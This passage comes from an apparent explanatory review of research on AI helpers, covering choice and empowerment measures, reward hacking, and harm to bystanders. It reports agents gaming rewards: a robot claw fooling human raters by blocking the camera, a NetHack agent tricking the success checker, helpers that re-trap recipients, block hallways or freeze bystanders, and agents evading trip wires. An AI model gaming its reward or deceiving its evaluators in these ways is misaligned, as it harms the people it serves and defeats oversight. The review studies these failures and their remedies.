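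Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a suitable horizon and discount factor prevent the failure. That held in the grid, but the researchers could recognise suitable settings because they knew where the apple was. A designer who doesn't know the recipient's goal can't check the settings this way. A twelve-step horizon also happened to cover everything in the grid, but no practical horizon covers everything a person might do.

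### Foraging and tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for larger games because the other two measures take too much computation. In *level-based foraging*, two agents can eat an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained a pair on a shared reward, froze one as the recipient, and replaced the other with a new helper trained to increase the recipient's immediate choice. Over five training runs, the recipient earned about as much reward with this helper as with one trained on the recipient's own reward, and far more than with a random partner or one trained only to explore.

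The measure works here because a recipient beside an apple has only one sensible action, waiting for its partner, so its policy has low entropy. Once the partner arrives and they eat the apple, the recipient can head for any of several others. Its immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with a random one.

In the tag game, three adversaries chase a recipient that moves more slowly than in the standard version, and three helpers try to protect it. The helpers learned to intercept the adversaries. When the helpers were trained on choice, the adversaries caught the recipient far less often than when there were no helpers or the helpers moved at random. They also caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the recipient's own reward. The helpers trained on choice also received a small penalty for leaving the playing area, but helpers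 trained on the recipient's reward with the same penalty still did worse than them.

Using the recipient's immediate choice as a stand-in for its reward produced better help than using the reward itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the stand-in is easier to learn from. The reward changes mainly when an adversary catches the recipient, while immediate choice changes at every step as the adversaries close in. They had also adjusted the game to show differences in less than a day of training, and the other helpers might have caught up later. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that immediate choice is a useful training signal, but weak evidence that it measures the recipient's welfare well.

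In both games, foraging and tag, the researchers computed the helper's reward directly from the recipient's policy so that errors in estimating the policy wouldn't affect the results. This gave the helper access to the exact probabilities of the recipient's next actions, which nobody has for a person. The researchers suggest that a helper could learn to estimate the policy by watching, and in the grids the helper did build its estimates from what it observed. The recipient's policy also came from training on the recipient's reward, so it carried some information about the goal that the helper supposedly did without.

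In a fourth experiment, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which disliked one kind and never tried to consume it. Training the helper to increase the consumers' choice worked as well as training it on their actual rewards. A disliked resource goes unused, so it adds nothing to the variety of what happens next. The helper therefore picks up each consumer's preferences through their effect on the consumer's behaviour, without ever representing a preference.

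### When the recipient is confused

Because immediate choice depends on the recipient's policy, it measures how undecided the recipient is as well as how free it is. Suppose the recipient has four moves open to it. If it is equally likely to make any of them, its immediate choice is

−4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

If it makes one move with probability 1, its immediate choice is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it makes one move with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, its immediate choice is about 1.36 bits. The same four moves are available in all three cases.

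The formula implies that the measure can rise when the recipient becomes confused, though Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report testing this. Suppose the recipient's apple is behind a closed door. No move brings the apple closer, so if the recipient chooses moves according to their value, all four are equally likely and its immediate choice is 2 bits. When the door opens, the recipient heads straight for the apple, and the figure falls towards 0. A helper that considered only this situation would score higher by leaving the door closed.

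In foraging and tag, the recipient happened to be sure of its move when it was in trouble, either stuck beside an apple or left with one way to escape. In other tasks, a recipient that is sure of its next move may just be making progress. Entropic choice shares this weakness because it also depends on how the recipient behaves. Discrete choice avoids it as long as the recipient has some chance of making every move, but then it counts places the recipient would hardly ever go.

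### Empowerment

An older measure separates what an agent can do from what it happens to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions determine its future state:

E(s) = max I(A; Sₜ₊ₙ | s), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is a sequence of n actions, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could choose for such sequences. I is the *mutual information* between the actions and the resulting state. It equals the variety of possible futures minus the part that remains unpredictable when we know what the agent did.

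If a turntable throws the recipient into one of four cells at random, the recipient's entropic choice is 2 bits, but its empowerment is 0 because its actions don't affect where it lands. If it has four moves that reliably lead to four different cells, its empowerment is 2 bits whether or not it knows where it wants to go. So a helper can't raise this kind of empowerment by confusing the recipient. But Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that the helper has to know which actions the recipient could take and needs a simulator to try them out. The helper can estimate their measures of choice just by watching the recipient.

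In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained helpers to raise a person's empowerment. In their example, a robot controls four doors, A to D. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment as much as opening all four, and the robot doesn't have to guess which door the person wants.

They compared this helper with one that infers goals. A simulated person heads for a goal on a grid, but only the helper can move the heavy blocks in the way. They ran 100 trials with the person either in the centre with a block on each side or trapped in a corner by two blocks. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

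| Helper | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Infers goal, two candidates, both wrong | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

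Goal inference is better when the list of goals is short and correct. When it isn't, the helper sometimes puts a block on top of the goal. The person then waits next to the block, the helper learns nothing new, and both are stuck. The empowerment helper never got stuck like this, but with it the person needed nearly twice as many steps from the centre as with the best goal-inferring helper.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for most tasks, so Du and colleagues also tried a proxy. Their algorithm simulates random actions and measures how widely the final positions vary. They tested it with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a marked site. An artificial copilot could override the player's inputs. It received a reward for landing on the site but wasn't given the site's location. Adding the empowerment proxy to its reward,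 with a weight of 0.001, raised the share of successful landings from 17% to 33%.

Players said the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over moving it sideways. They rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the researchers made the weight too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the craft from landing. A landed craft has few possible futures, so the landing site is a dead end, like the corridor in Franzmeyer's grid.

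Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's method on their own two grids. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and left the corridor free only with a horizon of 1, so no horizon they tried worked on both grids. They suspect the proxy mixes the helper's options with the recipient's, the same problem that led them to condition their estimates.

### Empowerment from actual behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures the influence of what a person actually does, which avoids simulating everything they could do. This measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the person's current action and later states, given how the person and the helper now behave. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the older measure *potential empowerment* and gives the example of a hiker, whose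 potential empowerment is highest on a summit with many trails leading down, and whose effective empowerment is high when they actually take different trails on different occasions.

Myers and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks to recognise which later states tend to follow a given situation. The helper's reward is the difference between an estimate that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The reward is large when knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict.

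Using actual behaviour brings back some of the problem with confused recipients. Over a single step in which every action leads to a different state, effective empowerment equals immediate choice, so the undecided recipient again gets 2 bits and the decided one 0. Over longer periods the problem is smaller. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use the fact that

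I(action; future) = H(action) − H(action | future) ≤ H(action)

The unpredictability of a person's action is therefore only an upper limit on their effective empowerment. If a recipient dithers back and forth, its later position reveals little about any one step, so the subtracted term cancels most of the unpredictability. But if it picks a path at random at a fork with no way back, its later position reveals which path it took, and its confusion counts in full as empowerment.

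Myers and colleagues made Du's grid harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, both methods performed about equally well, but with more blocks Du's helper did worse than one that moved at random, while Myers's still helped. They also tried *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, their helper's team scored 91, compared with 69 for a random helper, 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward, and 5 for Du's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, all the scores were low, but their helper's team again scored highest, with 8.4 against about 6 for the others. In one episode, the helper waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead, whereas a cook who cared only about the number of dishes might have finished the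 second pot.

Those experiments involved no real people, but Ellis and colleagues later ran one with 18 participants, using a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it to continue only while the text is predictable and to stop where it becomes uncertain. They assumed that the programmer has a decision to make at that point, so the assistant would write the routine parts and leave the important choices to the programmer. In the experiment, 78% of participants preferred this assistant to an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

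The study gives stronger evidence for stopping suggestions in time than for empowerment. People may have liked the assistant only because it made fewer and shorter suggestions than the one it competed with. Its training also used an upper limit on effective empowerment rather than effective empowerment itself. The method treats hard-to-predict text the same way whether the programmer faces an important decision or is lost and would welcome a longer suggestion.

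### Goals that close off options

Two theorems connect empowerment to reward. Myers and colleagues prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, β describes how consistently the person chooses good actions, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore rules out a low average reward. The proof assumes a long enough horizon, that the person can reach every state, and that J averages over a range of possible goals that favours no state over another. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that learns its reward late and then picks the best of the behaviours it has practised. If the rewards of different states are independent and equally spread, its average reward is at least a fixed fraction of the mutual information between those behaviours and the states they lead to.

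They also show that this guarantees little. Suppose an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one starting point, while from another it can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one. The first starting point can have higher empowerment even though the second has higher average reward. When states vary continuously, empowerment can grow without limit even as the options become almost equal in value. For example, a cook who can set an oven to the nearest thousandth of a degree has a vast number of distinguishable futures, but the cakes would be almost identical.

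The guarantee fails when some states are much more likely to matter than others, and this is its most serious limit for a helper. Empowerment can then be arbitrarily large even though the options it counts are worth almost nothing. Most of what people want lies in a few states, and some of those states, like the end of the corridor, lead to few others.

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer options for where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how increasing one person's options can reduce a bystander's, so the designer also has to decide whose options count. Myers and colleagues also note that reversing the sign of the reward produces an agent that takes options away.

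A helper that knew what the family wanted would not make this mistake, but it would have to go back to inferring goals. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. In their grid, a helper that had wrongly put a block on the goal could have recovered by switching to empowerment, because moving the block away gives the waiting person more places to go. In the corridor, the helper would have to switch from maximising choice to inferring the recipient's goal from their repeated attempts to get past the helper.

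## How can a reward for helping be gamed?

A helper that blocks a corridor because the recipient has more choice outside it is *reward hacking*, meaning that it raises its proxy reward in a way that harms the outcome the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and found that almost every proxy allows it.

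### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The definition compares the proxy with the *true reward*, the number that would measure what the designer actually wants. The two are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and an improvement on the proxy can never make things worse.

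Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

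A robot that can act at random can game the second proxy too. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward by 0.9.

In general, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) This is easy to show if the agent can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Unless two non-constant rewards are already hackable, they share a best policy and a worst policy, so we can rescale both rewards to give the worst policy 0 and the best 1. If some other policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.8 on the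 true reward, the agent can switch to following the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst one otherwise. This mixture scores 0.65 on both, so the switch raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only way to rule this out is for every policy to have the same score on both scales.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no useful proxy reward is unhackable for agents whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. This holds even if the designer ignores policies with a low proxy return or considers only nearly deterministic policies. A useful unhackable proxy is certain to exist only if the designer restricts the agent to a finite list of policies.

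Approval, choice and progress towards an inferred goal are all hackable, because none of them can be expected to rank every possible policy exactly as the recipient's welfare does. An altruism weight that is slightly off is hackable too, but the error can be harmless. Suppose the helper can either fetch a berry worth 0.4 to itself or hold the door so that the recipient gets an apple worth 1, and the designer sets the weight to 0.5 when the right value is 0.6. A policy that holds the door with probability 0.75, and otherwise does nothing, scores 0.375 under the designer's weight and 0.45 under the right one. Fetching the berry scores 0.4 under both. The two objectives rank these two policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable, but a fully trained helper always holds the door under either weight, so the mistake does no harm.

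A proxy is therefore hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if training never finds that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts a proxy's failure to reward good behaviour that nobody expects, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which five of nine hand-built proxies led to hacking.

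### Proxies that work until training exploits them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to what designers worry about. A designer usually picks a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the *base policy*. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The slightly wrong altruism weight would not lead to hacking under it if the base policy were, say, a helper that holds the door half the time.

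One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, the two are correlated. But cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation the designer relied on couldn't predict what would happen if a car did. Similarly, among people going about their business, those with more open doors may well be better off, but we can infer little from this about people whose helper controls the doors.

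Early improvement can also be misleading, because the true reward may fall later in training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxies in gridworlds and other small environments while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. If the proxy is reasonably close to the true reward, the easiest early gains raise both. Eventually the agent reaches a limit in that direction. For example, a helper that already stands on a switch all the time can't do so any more often. Further training then has to raise the proxy in another way, which may lower the true reward. The rewards in these experiments were random numbers, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for carefully designed rewards.

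### Creating the need

A helper can game its reward by creating the need it is rewarded for meeting. Suppose the recipient starts in a trap, and the helper earns a reward of 1 for each rescue. The helper can also trap the recipient again, for a penalty of 0.1. There are ten steps, and each rescue or trapping takes one.

An honest helper rescues the recipient on the first step and earns 1. A helper that rescues on steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and re-traps on the steps between earns 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, because each trapping subtracts 0.1. It doesn't trap on step 10 because there would be no time for another rescue. The recipient is free at the end of all ten steps with the honest helper, but only six with the second helper. A helper can also gain by trapping a recipient who starts out free, because five trappings and five rescues earn 4.5, while leaving the recipient alone earns nothing.

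The best-known case of this kind is a thought experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). An office robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, so it makes new ones to clean.

Agents that weren't helpers have learned similar cycles in training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, most of them first-hand. In one, teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, and the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. In another, an agent in a boat race earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, scoring on average 20% more than human players.

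In both games the environment undid the agent's work, so the agent only had to wait. A helper that re-traps the recipient has to undo its own work, which takes one extra action, and it must learn during training that this action leads to more reward. That seems like a small step, but these cases don't show how often a trained helper would learn to do it.

### Paying for the recipient's condition

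The cycle pays because the reward counts rescues and ignores the damage between them. Suppose the designer pays for the change in the recipient's condition instead. Let Φ (phi) be 1 when the recipient is free and 0 when it is trapped, and let the reward on each step be

Φ(after) − Φ(before)

A rescue still earns 1, but trapping the recipient now loses 1 in addition to the 0.1 penalty. Five rescues and four re-trappings earn 5 − 4 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 for a single rescue. The rewards for opposite changes in the recipient's condition cancel out, so no cycle can earn a net reward, and apart from the 0.1 penalties, the total depends only on the recipient's condition at the start and at the end.

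The example is a case of a *potential-based reward*. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and the reward for moving from one state to the next is

γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

where γ is the discount factor, which was 1 in the example. Over T steps the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

Potential-based rewards can fail to encourage prompt help. With γ = 1, a helper that leaves the recipient in the trap for nine steps and frees it on the tenth earns the same as one that acts at once. With γ below 1 and no final step, the helper has no incentive to help at all. If γ is 0.9, the rescue earns 0.9, but every later step on which the recipient stays free earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted sum of these losses is 0.9, which cancels the reward for the rescue, so every policy earns the same total. Designers therefore add potential-based rewards to some other reward.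 They can speed up learning by rewarding progress early, without changing which policy is best.

The other reward must still make helping worthwhile. A reward of 1 for each step that ends with the recipient free does this, and it favours an early rescue. The table compares the three rewards over the ten steps.

| Reward | One rescue, on step 1 | Five rescues, four re-trappings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per rescue | 1 | 4.6 |
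| Change in the recipient's condition | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 per step that ends with the recipient free | 10 | 5.6 |

The loss from trapping the recipient also cancels the gain from freeing it only if the count is unbroken. If the count restarts every morning, and the helper can trap the recipient overnight without losing reward, then rewarding changes in the recipient's freedom again encourages the helper to trap and free it repeatedly. Rewarding each step the recipient is free avoids this, provided that the count includes the nights.

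Rewarding a helper for the recipient's condition removes the gain from repeated rescues, but the reward then depends entirely on Φ, the score for that condition. The helper can also raise Φ by changing the recipient or by interfering with whatever measures its condition.

### Changing the recipient

Suppose the recipient wants four apples and has one, and the proxy is the share of its wants that have been met. The helper can fetch three more apples, with a penalty of 0.1 for each, and score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it can instead make the recipient want only one apple through a single action with the same 0.1 penalty, it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The recipient is fully satisfied in both cases, but has three fewer apples in the second.

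The claim that helpers would do this rests mostly on argument. Amodei and colleagues point out that if a person's response determines an agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, but they don't report an experiment. A helper might also raise a recipient's immediate choice by keeping the recipient confused, but this is just as hypothetical.

A designer could score the helper by what the recipient wanted at the start, so that in the example the helper would gain nothing by changing the recipient's wants. Assistance games already work this way, because θ stays fixed throughout the game. But people change their minds, often for good reasons. If the recipient learns that the apples are rotten, a helper scored by the recipient's original wants will keep fetching them. Penalising the helper for influencing the recipient's wants would be no better, since it would lose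 reward for pointing out the rot. To distinguish informing from manipulating, the reward would have to specify which influences are legitimate, and that is at least as hard to write down as the recipient's welfare.

### Influencing the measurement

A helper can also influence the signal meant to measure the benefit, without changing the recipient. The evidence from trained agents is much stronger for this kind of gaming.

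Dharna and colleagues include an experiment in which a simulated robot claw was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short clips, all shown from a single camera, and chose the one that looked closer to success. Their choices determined the robot's reward. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding the object. Some early movements happened to look like grasping, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common, so the robot could learn this without any intent to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

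The claw closely resembles a helper that earns reward from a person's approval, and so do language models that learn to please their users. But the people judging the claw had no stake in the object. A recipient who needed it would soon have noticed that it was still on the table. Approval is probably a worse guide when the benefit is slow to appear or hard for the recipient to check.

Automatic measurements are just as easy to fool. In a gridworld that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. Robots trained on the proxy had a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the base policy. Dharna and colleagues report on an agent in the dungeon game NetHack that was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It reached a success rate of 40%, which no earlier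 method had reached, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. These make other monsters change their appearance at random, and when one happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, distinguish *reward gaming*, where an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A helper that changed the reward stored in its own memory would be tampering. The two problems seem to need different fixes, because a more accurate reward function does not protect the machine that stores the reward. But the boundary is blurred, because a reward function can penalise tampering if the state includes the effects of tampering, as Skalse and colleagues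 observe. In that case, failing to penalise it is also a mistake in the reward function.

One precaution is to fix the measurement before training, so that the helper can't influence it. Amodei and colleagues suggest this, but acknowledge that it prevents the designer from improving the reward later. That can matter a lot, as an Atari result reproduced by Leike and colleagues shows. Researchers trained a model to predict what people would reward, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the frozen model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Continued feedback would let people correct such errors, but it would also give the agent new opportunities to influence that feedback.

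### Comparison with a world without the helper

A different remedy is to reward the helper only for the difference it makes. The reward is the recipient's condition minus a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what that condition would have been if the helper had done nothing. If the recipient in the trap would have escaped by itself on the third step, it would have been free at the end of eight of the ten steps. A helper that frees it at once adds two free steps and gets a reward of 2. If the recipient would never have been trapped without the helper, the baseline is ten free steps, and the helper loses reward whenever it traps the recipient.

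The comparison requires a prediction of what the recipient would have done alone and a definition of doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues discuss such baselines as a way to limit an agent's side effects, and note that for a robot carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly is not passive. The door scene has the same problem. If the comparison begins while the helper is standing on the switch, doing nothing keeps the door open and the helper gets no credit for staying, but it gets all the credit if the comparison begins one step earlier.

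Penalising any change from the initial state might avoid these difficulties, but Amodei and colleagues warn that the agent would then resist changes from every other source, including other agents. A helper trained this way might stop the recipient from moving its own furniture. If the comparison instead restarts at every step and looks only one step ahead, it misses delayed harm. A helper that sets a snare that closes two steps later is not penalised, because the recipient's next state is the same with or without the snare, and the helper can still earn a reward for the rescue.

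The designer could also measure the baseline by observing a second agent that gets no help. An example from Dharna and colleagues' collection suggests how this could fail. PAIRED trains two agents together with a third, which sets their tasks and is rewarded for the gap between their scores. In a robotics version, the third agent appeared to apply stronger forces to one agent while making the task easier for the other. The researchers never fully established how it told the two apart. A helper rewarded for the gap between its recipient and a comparison agent would have the same incentive to make the comparison agent worse off.

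### Limits on optimisation

If the true reward rises at first and falls later, a designer can stop training before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their stopping rule never lets the true reward fall, provided that the designer can set an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates that distance. In their experiments, the rule worked every time, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

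Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead let training continue but penalise a policy for departing from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure improvements in standard deviations. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy spends its time. It is 0 if nothing has changed. It is 1 if the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, and 4 if they took up a fifth.

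Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, this lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

Human assistants could provide the base policy for a helper. Suppose they re-trap people on 0.1% of their steps, perhaps by accident, while the dishonest helper does so on 40%. χ² is then at least 159, and with r at 0.8 the proxy would have to rise by about 7.6 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any benefit. The penalty strongly discourages the cycle, but it would also discourage an excellent new way of helping that human assistants hardly ever use.

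The table gives the true reward in four of their test environments. In the pandemic simulation the policy sets lockdown rules, and in the diabetes simulation it gives insulin.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
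| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

With the penalty, training on the proxy beat the base policy in every environment. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to estimate r and might not find the best strength.

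Amodei and colleagues also consider a cruder limit, a cap on the reward. The cap has to apply to the total reward for rescues, because capping each step at 1 does not affect the rescue cycle. Capping the total at 1 reduces the cycle's return from 4.6 to 0.6. But if the recipient later falls into another trap by accident, the helper gets no further reward for rescuing it.

### Uncertainty about the reward

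A designer can also train the helper to treat the written reward as one of several possible rewards. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting from the assumption that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, which would discourage large interventions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

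Whether this helps depends on which rewards are in the set. Suppose the helper considers two possible rewards, 1 per rescue and 1 per free step, and scores each policy as a share of the highest return possible under each. The honest helper earns 1 out of a possible 4.6 for rescues, a score of 0.22, and scores 1 for free steps. The helper that re-traps four times scores 1 for rescues and 0.56 for free steps. If the two rewards are given equal probability, re-trapping averages 0.78 and honest help averages 0.61. Honest help scores higher only if the reward per rescue is given a probability below about 36%.

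Even an extremely cautious helper, which maximises the worse of its two scores, doesn't follow the honest policy. It re-traps the recipient three times, which scores 0.80 for rescues and 0.67 for free steps. A helper that is unsure whether the good reward or the bad one is correct still partly optimises the bad one, so somebody has to recognise that counting rescues is a poor measure of help.

Testing can reveal a bad reward before it does much harm. Amodei and colleagues propose *trip wires*, weaknesses that the designer deliberately leaves in place and monitors. In the rescue example, the designer could leave a spare trap within the helper's reach and stop training as soon as the helper used it on the recipient. They warn that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways.

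## What happens to those the helper was not told to help?

A helper can do what its designer wanted for the recipient and still harm someone else. Suppose the switch that opens the recipient's door also closes a second door, which a third agent must pass through to reach its apple. A helper rewarded when the recipient eats will stand on the switch, and its return is the same whether or not the third agent eats. The third agent is a *bystander*, someone the helper affects but whose welfare is not in the helper's objective, so its altruism weight is in effect 0.

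If the designer wanted only the recipient's welfare, this isn't reward hacking, and measuring that welfare better wouldn't help the bystander. The situation isn't unusual, since a robot that assists a nurse also works among patients and other staff. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a 2026 review of assistants built on language models, also describes effects on people other than the user.

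### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested this with a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. (The current version of the paper is titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.) They call the recipient the "user", and measure harm to the bystander by its empowerment, meaning how much its own actions determine where it ends up. Let J(π) be the bystander's average discounted empowerment over time when the helper follows policy π. The bystander's loss is

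D = J(π_ref) − J(π)

where π_ref is the policy of a reference helper. The trained helper disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The reference in the experiments is a helper that acts at random.

The researchers also prove that a helper will disempower the bystander if it takes trade-off actions more often than the reference helper, unless the rest of its behaviour makes up for the loss. A trade-off action is one that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some set amount. For example, if the helper takes three more of these actions per episode, each lowers the bystander's total by at least 0.5 bits, and its other actions give back at most 1 bit, then the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits, ignoring discounting. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses. It doesn't show how often training produces trade-off actions, which has to be tested by experiment.

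### Blocked hallways and frozen bystanders

In Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander each receive 1 point for reaching their own goal. Their rewards are independent, and both can stand on the same goal at once, so their goals don't inherently conflict. However, they can't walk through each other, and only the helper can move the boxes on the grid.

In one hand-built layout, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to come out of a narrow hallway. The helper, which can push and pull adjacent boxes, learned to free the user by pushing a box to one side. This blocked the hallway, and the helper never pulled the box back. Yang and colleagues point out that moving out of the way would have helped the user just as much. But the helper got no reward for the bystander's freedom, so its reward did not favour the harmless solution.

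When the helper could no longer pull boxes, it did less for the user and harmed the bystander about as much as before, and a box pushed into the wrong place could be stuck there for good. In a third layout, the helper had no body and moved boxes from a distance, so it could not get in anyone's way itself, but it still disempowered the bystander. In a fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more as training went on. The helper in that case was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, not for disabling anyone.

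The result was the same in all four layouts whether the helper maximised estimated empowerment, the proxy from Du and colleagues, or Franzmeyer's discrete or entropic choice. The researchers then made 110 variants of the hallway layout by moving the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. The empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including variants in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the helper couldn't block it with the box. The 110 variants are less evidence than they seem, because they all have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and so the same bottleneck.

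The current version of the paper adds results from 400 generated layouts on 5 × 5 grids. The helper disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of them, depending on what it could do and what it was rewarded for. Among helpers that could freeze the bystander, the rate was 96% for those that pursued the user's goal and 27% for those that maximised the user's empowerment.

The gap probably arises because the two rewards create different incentives to freeze a bystander in the user's path. A helper rewarded when the user arrives gains whenever freezing the bystander keeps it out of the way, and loses nothing by freezing it at other times. A helper rewarded for the user's estimated empowerment usually gains little from freezing the bystander. That estimate comes from simulations in which everyone moves at random after the first step, and a bystander takes up one cell whether it is frozen or moving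 at random.

The 96% figure is a serious problem for goal inference because the helper's observations already included the user's goal. Better inference therefore would not have protected the bystander, and might have made things worse by giving the helper a more precise reason to clear people out of the user's way. But we can't conclude from the 27% figure that empowerment is safe, since an empowerment helper learned to freeze the bystander in the hand-built layout.

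These rates don't estimate how often a household robot would harm bystanders. The layout generator traps the user with boxes at the start and puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander has much more to lose than the user. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time, though they say the user needn't start out trapped.

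### Adding the bystander's empowerment

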